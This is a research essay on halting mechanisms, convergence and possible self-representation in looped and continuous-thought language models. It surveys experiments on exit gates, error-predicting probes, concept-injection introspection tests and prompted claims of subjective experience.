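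Monkeys can't rate their confidence, but they can turn down a risky choice for a small, certain reward, as in the test suggested earlier for lapses in working memory. *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) reports that the parietal neurons that represent a forming decision also carry information about how certain it is. This looks like a single state that is about both the dots and the decision. However, *Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task* (Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco, 2017) reproduces the monkeys' choices and neural activity with a network that has several attractors, and interprets the task as a learned association between stimulus and response. On that view, ambiguous dots lead to the safe option much as rising dots lead to the response for "up", and nothing in the network is about its own decision.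 The experiment with reversed frames doesn't rule this out for people, because reversing the frames changed what they saw as well as how long they took. A cleaner test would slow the decision without changing the display.

If confidence has content, it is probably about whether the choice is right. People use confidence to decide how much to learn from a mistake and how to plan their next move, and it helps them only if it reliably indicates whether they chose correctly. The time taken to decide is evidence of this, just as the bend in a thermostat's metal strip is evidence of the room's temperature. On this view, the observers who saw the reversed frames were slightly wrong about their own decisions, since they became less confident without becoming less accurate.

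### Learning when to stop

In 2016 Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, a way for a recurrent network to learn how many steps to take on each input. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) describes how an extra unit produces a number between 0 and 1 after each step, and the network stops when the total reaches 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01 and the outputs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops after the third step. Training includes a "ponder cost", a penalty for taking more steps.

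PonderNet, which Andrea Banino and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats each output as the probability of stopping now if the network hasn't stopped already. The same three outputs give probabilities of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.336 of stopping at steps one, two and three. Training pulls this distribution towards a target distribution that favours early stops. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026), the ponder cost needs tuning for each task, PonderNet is sensitive to the choice of target distribution, and networks that learn to halt often get stuck stopping too early.

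Huginn, a looped language model, has no halting unit. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) instead compare its next-word probabilities after successive steps. They stop when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, falls below 0.0005. This residual is computed from the output instead of the state. The model stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took 3.5 more steps on average on questions about moral scenarios. Stopping early barely affected its score on a conversation test, 5.56 against 5.63.

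Ouro, another looped language model, can loop up to four times and has a trained exit gate (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). After each loop, the gate turns a weighted sum of the activities in the state into a probability of exiting. These probabilities combine as in PonderNet, and the model exits when the cumulative probability passes a threshold set by the user. With the numbers above and a threshold of 0.5, it would exit at the third loop.

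Zhu and colleagues train the gate in two stages. In the first, it learns together with the language model. Later loops tend to predict better, so the gate favours them, they receive more training, and eventually nothing exits early. A term that rewards spread-out exit probabilities prevents this. In the second stage, the language model stays fixed and the gate learns from whether each loop helped. If a loop reduced the prediction error by I, the target probability of continuing is

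σ(50(I − 0.005))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, but no improvement at all still gives 0.44, so even a useless loop provides only a weak reason to stop.

The gate's target is still a good candidate for content about the system itself, because it concerns whether more of the model's own computation would help. The gate is wrong if it signals an exit when another loop would have improved the prediction. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gate reached about 66 per cent accuracy at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 64 per cent before the second stage. But simply stopping when the state's residual was small came within one or two points of the gate's accuracy.

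### What the gate responds to

Later work suggests that Ouro's gate may not adapt to each word. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that most words left at the second or third loop, depending on the threshold, and usually at the same loop as the word before. They attribute this to the term that rewards spread, which applies to each word separately. It discourages the gate from sending an easy word out at the first loop and keeping a hard one until the fourth, even though the average across words would be just as spread out. When they applied the term to that average instead, exits varied much more in small models trained from scratch.

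They also point out that Ouro's released code always computes all four loops, because later words may need the results. The gate only selects which loop's output to use. When they let later words reuse the deepest results available, the gate could stop the computation early, which cut computation by up to 30 per cent without a loss in performance.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight looped models. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, the model's top choice of word was already final after one loop for 76 to 89 per cent of generated words. When Ouro ran for six loops, its gate signalled an exit 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that point. The later exit may still be justified, since extra loops can improve the probabilities without changing the top choice.

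The state also did not always settle when the model's choice of word became final. In the smaller base version of Ouro, the state settled for only 10 to 19 per cent of words, although most choices were final after the first loop. Huginn's state settled for nearly all words, but its top choice changed about one and a half times per word along the way. Difficulty had little effect on settling, as the share of words that settled changed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics test in every model.

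One explanation is that a gate trained with its model changes what it is supposed to monitor. During training, the gate's exit probabilities also determine how much the error at each loop counts. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) instead gave each loop's error a fixed weight when training small models on arithmetic. Simple rules, such as stopping when the model was confident enough, then often matched or beat learned gates.

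Training a monitor after the model is trained doesn't clearly help either. Pagadala trained a probe on a frozen Ouro model to predict whether the model's answer would change again. On 8,517 test questions, the probe saved about 5 percentage points more computation than Ouro's gate under one method of setting thresholds, and about 2 points less under another. It had no clear advantage over an untrained rule based on KL divergence. On one unfamiliar test, it stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.3 points of accuracy, exceeding the 1-point limit.

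Logan found a larger gap in favour of the untrained rule. In a small looped model, the average KL divergence between successive outputs fell from 0.39 at the second loop to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. Half the tokens (words or pieces of words) had converged by about the sixth loop, but a tenth were still changing at the eighth. Spaces converged first and content words last. Stopping each token when its output stopped changing gave the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94 loops, while a trained router needed 7.99.

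Logan's explanation is that the untrained rule observes the change, while the router has to predict it from one state. That state contains the information, but extracting it may take as much computation as running another loop. The result comes from one model and one training run at this size, so the gap may be unusually large or small.

### Settling on the wrong answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by revising its state in rounds. After each round, a halting head determines whether to stop, and training rewards it for stopping when the current answer is correct. Ouro's halting target is instead how much another loop would help.

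The halting head saves computation, but the model doesn't need it to reach its usual accuracy. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) ran HRM with a fixed amount of computation, and it solved 55.4 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus, about the same as its original score of 55 per cent. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) used the head to filter answers. They gave the model several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, discarded runs that the head never halted, and combined the remaining answers by voting. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Some of that increase must come from the voting, so the increase doesn't show how well the head recognizes wrong answers.

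HRM's designers assumed that the state would stop changing once it gave the right answer. They needed this assumption to justify the training shortcut that leaves out the division in implicit differentiation. Ren and Liu found that the assumption held for the hard test puzzles the model solved. But when puzzles had only a row or a single cell missing, the model often found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept its solutions only about 75 per cent of the time, and it sometimes failed from the start on puzzles with one empty cell. The training set contained only hard puzzles, so the model had little training in leaving a nearly finished puzzle alone. Adding partly solved versions removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9 per cent.

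The model also settles on wrong answers. In some runs the state stayed near a wrong fixed point for many rounds before it jumped to the right one, and in others it never left. Both the wrong and the right fixed points attracted nearby states. A residual of zero doesn't show which kind the model has reached, just as it didn't show whether a memory was true or false.

A different signal, the number of conflicts in the grid, could distinguish a wrong fixed point from the right answer. Ren and Liu count how often a digit appears more than once in a row, column or box. The count is zero only for a legal grid, and it can be calculated without knowing the solution. In the case they plot, the wrong fixed point is a shallow local minimum of this count, so HRM has to pass through grids with slightly more conflicts to reach the right answer. Ren and Liu don't claim that HRM computes the count. If it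 did and used the result to leave wrong fixed points, it would have a signal about the quality of its own answer.

### Motion that doesn't affect the answer

Park and Rusch study the opposite problem, in which a network has its answer but its state keeps moving. Suppose one part of the state oscillates around its resting value and shrinks by a factor r at each step. If this part affects the others and they would otherwise settle faster, they end up settling at its rate. The time to come within a small distance δ is then roughly

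log(1/δ) / (−log r)

For a δ of 0.001, this is about 66 steps if r is 0.9 and about 690 if it is 0.99.

They tested this on the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops when its residual is small. Near a correct solution, they removed only the slow, alternating part of the remaining displacement and let the model continue. The rest of the state settled sooner, by about as much as their equations predicted, and the answer didn't change. But suppressing the oscillation before the answer was stable made the model less accurate, so some of the oscillation was useful.

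Their own model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), deals with this by ignoring changes that can't affect the answer. For each cell of a puzzle, it stores a list of complex numbers, which one can picture as arrows. Turning all of a cell's arrows by the same angle doesn't change the answer, so the stopping rule rotates the arrows of successive states to match as closely as possible before measuring the change between them. A state that only rotates counts as settled, although it never satisfies x = f(x) in the ordinary sense.

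On Sudoku, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps and FPRM after 122. FPRM stopped on every puzzle and got 8.9 per cent wrong, so stopping did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. QRR stopped on 98 per cent of puzzles and got 0.1 per cent of those wrong. Since its overall accuracy was 97.9 per cent, it must have failed nearly all the puzzles on which it did not stop. QRR's stopping may be a better sign of a correct answer simply because QRR has fewer wrong fixed points, as it also solves more puzzles. On mazes with a single solution, the two models were much closer, with 1.5 and 1.8 per cent of stopped runs wrong.

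### Who reads the signal

| System | Signal | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn and Logan's model | Change in the output | A threshold in the program |
| FPRM and QRR | Change in the state | A threshold in the program |
| Ouro | Expected benefit of another loop | A trained gate, then the user's threshold |
| HRM | Expected correctness of the answer | A trained head |
| People judging dots | Time taken and strength of the evidence | Other processes in the brain |

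A threshold in the program could stop the network at the right moment even if nothing in the network carried information about its progress. A trained head is closer to being part of the system. Ouro's gate is only a weighted sum, so whatever it responds to is already present in the state as a pattern of activity. Since the gate and the language model learn together at first, training could make this pattern a record of how finished the rest of the state is. One part of the state would then be about another, as Kriegel's two-part account requires. But the gate's output never returns to the loop, so the language model can't use it to guide the next step.

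QRR contains a signal that does return. At each step the network proposes a new state, and the difference F between the proposal and the present state goes into a running average:

p = βm + (1 − β)F

Here m is the previous average and β is a learned number between 0 and 1. The state moves by p, and p also becomes an input to the next step, so the computation receives a record of how its own state has been changing. Without this mechanism, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 97.9 to 87.8 per cent.

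The record is useful, but that doesn't make it a representation. A pendulum's speed also reflects how its angle is changing and affects what happens next. Removing the running average took away both the state's momentum and the network's access to the record, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them mattered.

### State, correctness or difficulty

A halting signal could track whether the state has settled, whether the answer is right, or how hard the input is. These are usually correlated, since networks tend to settle quickly on right answers when puzzles are easy. An experiment has to separate them, and puzzle-solving networks are convenient for this because the experimenter can choose the starting state.

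| Situation | If it tracks settling | If it tracks correctness | If it tracks difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzle, state at the right fixed point | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| Hard puzzle, state at a wrong fixed point | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Easy puzzle, right answer, state still moving | Continue | Stop | Stop |

Ren and Liu have found cases of all three kinds in HRM, so its halting head would be a good place to start. The head was trained to predict correctness, but if it is as likely to signal a halt at wrong fixed points as at right ones, it has learned to detect settling instead.

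This would show what the signal tracks. An experimenter would also have to falsify the signal to find out whether a network uses it as information about itself. In QRR, one could let the state move normally but give the next step a false record of that movement. If the network then treated a moving state as settled, and its answers got worse, it would be making a mistake about its own state.

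## Looped and continuous-thought language models

A puzzle-solving network outputs only a grid, so it is hard to tell whether its state contains anything besides the puzzle. A language model can at least answer questions about itself. Two designs also let it process an internal state before producing a word. A looped language model passes the state through the same layers several times, and a continuous-thought model feeds the state back in as if it were the next word.

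### One token through Huginn

Huginn, the looped model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has 3.5 billion parameters and consists of three parts. The prelude, its first two layers, turns each token into a list of 5,280 numbers, written e. The model then applies the core, its four middle layers, repeatedly. The coda, its last two layers, turns the result into a probability for each possible next token.

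Take the token "3" in a maths question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette". The prelude computes e from this token and the words before it. The core's state s starts as random noise. In each loop, the model joins s to e, compresses the 10,560 numbers to 5,280, and passes them through the four layers, where the token can also draw on the states of earlier tokens:

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

After 32 loops, the coda reads s and predicts the next token. By then the token has passed through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

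Geiping and colleagues trained their model with a randomly varying number of loops, averaging 32. The finished model solved 42 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems with 32 loops and written-out reasoning, and none with one loop.

An earlier training run had failed because the core learned to ignore the state it received, and that model predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. A core that ignores the state completely gives the same output in every loop, so it satisfies x = f(x) as trivially as a feedforward network does.

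### One token through Coconut

Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a way of training an ordinary language model, in late 2024. Normally, the model's last layer holds a vector at the end of a question, which the model uses to compute a probability for each possible next word. The model then picks one word and takes that word, but not the vector, as its next input.

Coconut uses the model's internal vector as the next input instead of first converting it into a word. Suppose the vector gives 60% weight to adding two numbers and 40% to multiplying them. An ordinary model has to write down one option, but Coconut's next step receives a vector that can still reflect both. After several of these "continuous thoughts", the model returns to words. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes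 several designs as similar to Coconut, including SIM-CoT (2025).

Huginn overwrites the same token's state on each loop, whereas Coconut puts each thought in a new position, where later thoughts can attend to it. A continuous-thought model therefore keeps a record of its past states, which would be useful for monitoring itself. But the sequence it attends to grows at every step, so no single rule f applies throughout, and even if two consecutive thoughts were identical, the next could be different.

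Some designs combine the two approaches. Huginn can start a new token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which saves one or two loops and needs no extra training. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) refines a fixed number of thought vectors together by passing them repeatedly through a shared transformer. After every pass except the last, the model estimates the final thoughts and adds this estimate to the state for the next pass.

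Such an estimate can be wrong, and the next pass uses it, but these features do not show that it is about the model's own later states. The first draft of an essay also approximates the final version, guides the next draft and can be wrong, but it is about the essay's subject. The model takes its estimate from the mean of a bell curve. The curve's width indicates how uncertain the estimate is, so it would be a better candidate for self-information, but only the mean goes back into the loop.

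### Settling, orbiting and drifting

Geiping and colleagues plotted how the states of individual tokens moved from loop to loop. Many converged, but the "3" in a question about an omelette went into an orbit. In another question, the token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a "slider". Each token behaved similarly regardless of the noise it started from.

These plots show selected tokens, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point. It also describes a different kind of cycle, which occurs within each loop. Suppose the first layer of a loop halves the state and adds 3, and the second subtracts 2. A state of 2 becomes 4 after the first layer and 2 again after the second. These values repeat in every loop, so each layer has its own fixed point even though the state changes between layers.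 The orbiting "3" differs because its state changes from one loop to the next.

Three of the four trained models in that analysis settled quickly: Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted into a looped model. The fourth, the smaller version of Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters, kept drifting. One likely reason is that Ouro receives the prompt only at the start, while the other three receive it again in every loop. In untrained networks, every design was unstable without this repeated input. Adding it stabilized most designs, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps, which rescale the activity.

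*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) reports that the state of a looped transformer nearly returned to its earlier direction every four loops, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The paper interprets this cycle as a simple algorithm that steps through a small set of states.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured how many loops each of Huginn's tokens took to settle. They counted a token as converged once every further loop changed its state by less than 2 per cent. The correlation between a token's position and its convergence depth was only 0.14, and some tokens settled before earlier ones, even though a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The tokens that settled first presumably depended little on the earlier ones that were still changing.

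Huang and colleagues also show that a settled model hardly needs the states from its earlier loops. Normally, the model stores a record of each token at every loop for later tokens to use. Keeping only the record from the final loop barely changes Huginn's accuracy on maths problems, but it ruins Ouro's. In their own models, they trained a small network to predict the final state directly when reading a prompt, which lowered average benchmark performance by between 1 and 4.5 points. A network that never performs the loops can therefore produce something close to the settled state, as with the first guess in an Attractor Model.

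### Stability and usefulness

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, added noise a tenth the size of the state to several models partway through their computation. In Huginn, the disturbance was multiplied by 0.892 on each loop, so only about 3 per cent of it would remain after 32 loops. In Sona, their own 543-million-parameter model, it grew by a factor of 1.067 per step. Two ordinary transformers also amplified disturbances, by factors of 1.011 and 1.060 per layer, so amplification is not unique to looped models.

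Sona has two blocks of layers and applies each four times. To test whether the four steps of the first block had different functions, Dau and colleagues ran the model for eight steps on that block alone. When it went through all four steps and then repeated the fourth, its prediction error was 2.2851 nats. When it repeated the first step eight times, the error was 2.2930, a difference of 0.0079. The steps moved the state in different directions, but this made almost no difference to the prediction error.

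The result is limited because both versions left out the second block. The complete model had an error of 1.4390, so Sona does need much of its computation. Amplification doesn't explain the result. After 1,000 more training steps, a copy of Sona trained with a varying number of loops still amplified disturbances by a factor of 1.053, compared with 1.069 for a copy trained with a fixed number. Huginn benefits from looping, but mostly in the early loops. Going from 16 to 32 loops reduced its error by only about 0.001 nats.

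Training can make a loop more stable. Yang and colleagues vary the number of loops during training and penalize the model when they estimate that one loop would enlarge a small displacement of the state too much. On grade-school maths, the smaller Ouro's performance fell 20.47 per cent from its peak after eight loops. With the new training, it fell 8.26 per cent, and the peak was 4.01 per cent higher.

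A looped language model can reach a stable fixed point and still give a wrong answer, as the puzzle solvers did with their grids. In small models trained to add four-digit numbers, some arrangements of the normalization steps let the state grow without limit. Others kept the state bounded, but it settled at points that gave wrong sums.

### Whether feeding a state back makes it about itself

Huginn computes each state from the previous one, as ordinary iterative calculations do. To find the square root of 2, for example, one can start with a guess g and repeatedly replace it with (g + 2/g)/2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Each guess is computed from the one before, but all of them are about the square root of 2.

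Each step of the rule does use information about the current guess, as a defender of reflexivity can point out. The rule in effect compares g with 2/g, and the gap between them shows how far off the guess is. Geiping and colleagues compare Huginn's loop to gradient descent, in which each step likewise depends on how the error changes around the current state. But the rule can use the gap only to move the guess. A model that could also use such information to express doubt, answer a question about its progress or ask for help would be a much better candidate for self-representation.

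Even the intermediate steps of a problem can be hard to find in these states. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's states loop by loop while the model did arithmetic without writing out its reasoning. The paper found little evidence of a structured chain of steps, although its methods could have missed one. Letting the model write out its reasoning made it much more accurate.

As with halting signals, information about a problem's difficulty can be mistaken for information about the model, so an experimenter has to keep the problem the same. The experimenter can then test whether the state predicts its own convergence or a coming error, whether the model can detect a change the experimenter makes to its state, and whether the model uses this information.

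### Counting loops and detecting convergence

Geiping and colleagues suggest that a slider's steady drift could count how many loops the model has completed. Such a count would be information about the computation rather than the question. However, they did not test whether anything in the model uses the drift this way, and it is a count only if something does.

Once a token's state reaches a fixed point, it can't record the number of loops, because it is the same after loop 41 as after loop 40. Logan notes that starting from noise and supplying the input again in every loop pushes the core towards a fixed point and away from memorizing the number of iterations. When Geiping and colleagues gave the core the step number directly, the models could not extrapolate.

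Sona receives a learned signal for each step. Because the steps within a block share their weights, this signal seems to be the main difference between them, apart from the state. If so, repeating the first step eight times gave the block the wrong step number most of the time, but the model performed almost as well.

A settled state could still contain a mark that it has settled, such as one number that changes from 0 to 1 when the others stop moving. Apart from work on halting, no one seems to have published a search for such a mark in a looped language model. The closest is Pagadala's probe, which predicts whether Ouro's answer will change again, but it too may be detecting easy questions.

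Huginn would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could run the same token from many different noise states, stop after a few loops, and train a probe to tell the runs that had nearly settled from the rest. Since the token and the text would be the same each time, the probe would have to rely on something else in the state. Even if the probe succeeded, the experimenter would still need to show that the model used that information.

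### Predicting a wrong answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports the most thorough search for signs of a coming error in a looped model. Kirin tested a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro on logic puzzles and used a probe to read the model's states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, including only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 75.8 per cent of random pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. The probabilities that the model gave to its own words were higher for the right attempt in only 51.5 per cent of pairs, close to chance.

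Question difficulty could explain much of this. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline that combined those word probabilities with facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it required, scored 68.1 per cent, and the probe scored 68.3. Combining the two raised the score to 73.4, but the uncertainty was large enough that the states may have added nothing.

Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, so the question's difficulty could not explain the result. The probe scored the right one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. This is better evidence, but a later check found that the probe did well mainly when the wrong attempt would reach its answer before the right one. A separate language model given only the same 48 tokens of text did about as well. Signs of a coming error may therefore be in Ouro's text as well as in its state. A similar test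 on maths problems had no clear result.

There is no evidence that Ouro uses this information. Kirin tried seven ways of pushing the state in a direction that should have improved the answers, and none had a consistent effect. Using a probe or Ouro's own exit gate to choose which questions received extra loops was not reliably better than choosing at random. The probe did help a program outside the model decide which finished answers to accept. When the program accepted 70 per cent of them, accuracy was 92.6 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent using surface features such as length.

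Two other results concern answers given to the model, not its own mistakes. Kirin trained probes to choose the best of several ready-made answers. At an early layer, their accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first loop to 56 in the second and 63 in the third, with chance at 28. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, found that probes on a late layer of Ouro got slowly worse at judging answers as the number of loops increased from one to eight, while the model's stated judgments generally improved. The difference in layers may explain the disagreement, as may Ouro's training with only four loops. In the maths part of the *Loop as a Bridge* test, Ouro judged answers written by a different language model.

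Dau and colleagues also trained a probe on Sona to detect solutions whose final answer they had altered. The probe did barely better than chance and got worse with each step. They attribute this to the design, because the part of the state that the probe reads receives only an average over the text, so changing one token hardly affects it.

### Injected concepts

Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment most directly aimed at self-detection in a looped model. For each of 50 concepts, they computed a vector capturing how Ouro's state for that concept differs from its average state for 100 others. They added one of these vectors to the state during a chosen loop and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. They ran 64 trials per concept and subtracted the rate at which Ouro claimed to detect a thought when they had injected nothing.

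Ouro was more likely to report an injection the closer the injection was to the final loop, but it became better at naming the concept only when the injection was in the final loop. If looping worked as introspection, an early injection should be easier to detect, because more loops would follow in which to detect it. A late injection may instead act more directly on the output. Adding a vector for "violin" just before the model produces its output makes "violin" a likely word, whether or not anything in the model detects the change.

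Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B, a model without loops, more likely to say yes to any question. This bias fully explained its apparent success at yes-or-no detection. Subtracting false alarms from trials without an injection, as in the Ouro experiment, does not correct for the bias, because it appears only when there is an injection. But Llama could identify which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent by chance, and a tendency to say yes can't explain that. It could do this only for injections in early layers.

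*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traced how models in three families do something similar. A small group of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change at all. A second small group, in a later layer, helps the model select the position. Interfering with the first group could stop the model from naming a position even when the second group was still supplying one.

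This is closer to self-representation than anything shown in a looped model. Parts of the network carry information about a change elsewhere in it, and the model uses this information in its answer, which can be wrong. One could still argue that the signal is about the text, as if one word were out of place. A test condition where a word really is out of place would help, because a model that responded the same way to that word and to the internal change would not be distinguishing its state from its input. In any case, Llama has no loop, so the ability to use this information doesn't require a state that maps to itself.

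A loop that settles might even make detection harder, because a network that completely erases a disturbance leaves nothing to detect. If an injected vector shrank in Huginn as fast as random noise does, about 10 per cent of it would be left after 20 loops. Olszowiec and colleagues found that noise fifty times the size of the starting state had little effect on models that receive the prompt again in every loop, while noise four times its size reduced Ouro's output to broken or unrelated text. The comparison is uneven, since the first group starts from noise and Ouro's starting state is its only copy of the prompt. Repeating the ten-sentence test on Huginn and Ouro would show whether the more stable model does worse.

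### Attractors in conversation

People also describe attractors in chatbot text. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) recounts an observation Anthropic published about its Claude 4 models. When two copies of a model talked freely, nearly all their conversations ended in a "spiritual bliss attractor state", in which they exchanged symbols and mantras and finally fell silent.

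When two copies of a model converse, the transcript carries the pattern from one turn to the next, because each copy reads the conversation so far before it replies. A different model could continue from the same transcript, whereas Ouro could not use a vector from Huginn. The transcript also gets longer with each message, so it never reaches a fixed point, except perhaps once both copies have stopped writing.

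Berg and colleagues tested whether a prompt could produce claims of experience. They instructed seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focus and to keep feeding output back into input, then asked about any direct subjective experience. Between 66 and 100 per cent of answers reported such experience, depending on the model. The researchers distinguish this prompted behaviour from recurrent feedback inside a network. A language model always feeds its own words back in as it writes, so the instruction changed what the models wrote about without changing their architecture.

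In a control condition, the models wrote a history of the Roman Empire, continuously building on their earlier output in the same way, before answering the same question. Six of the seven never reported an experience. Claude 4 Opus reported one in 82 per cent of trials after writing the history and in 100 per cent with no preparation. Feeding text back was therefore not enough to produce these claims in most models, and Claude 4 Opus made them without the special prompt.
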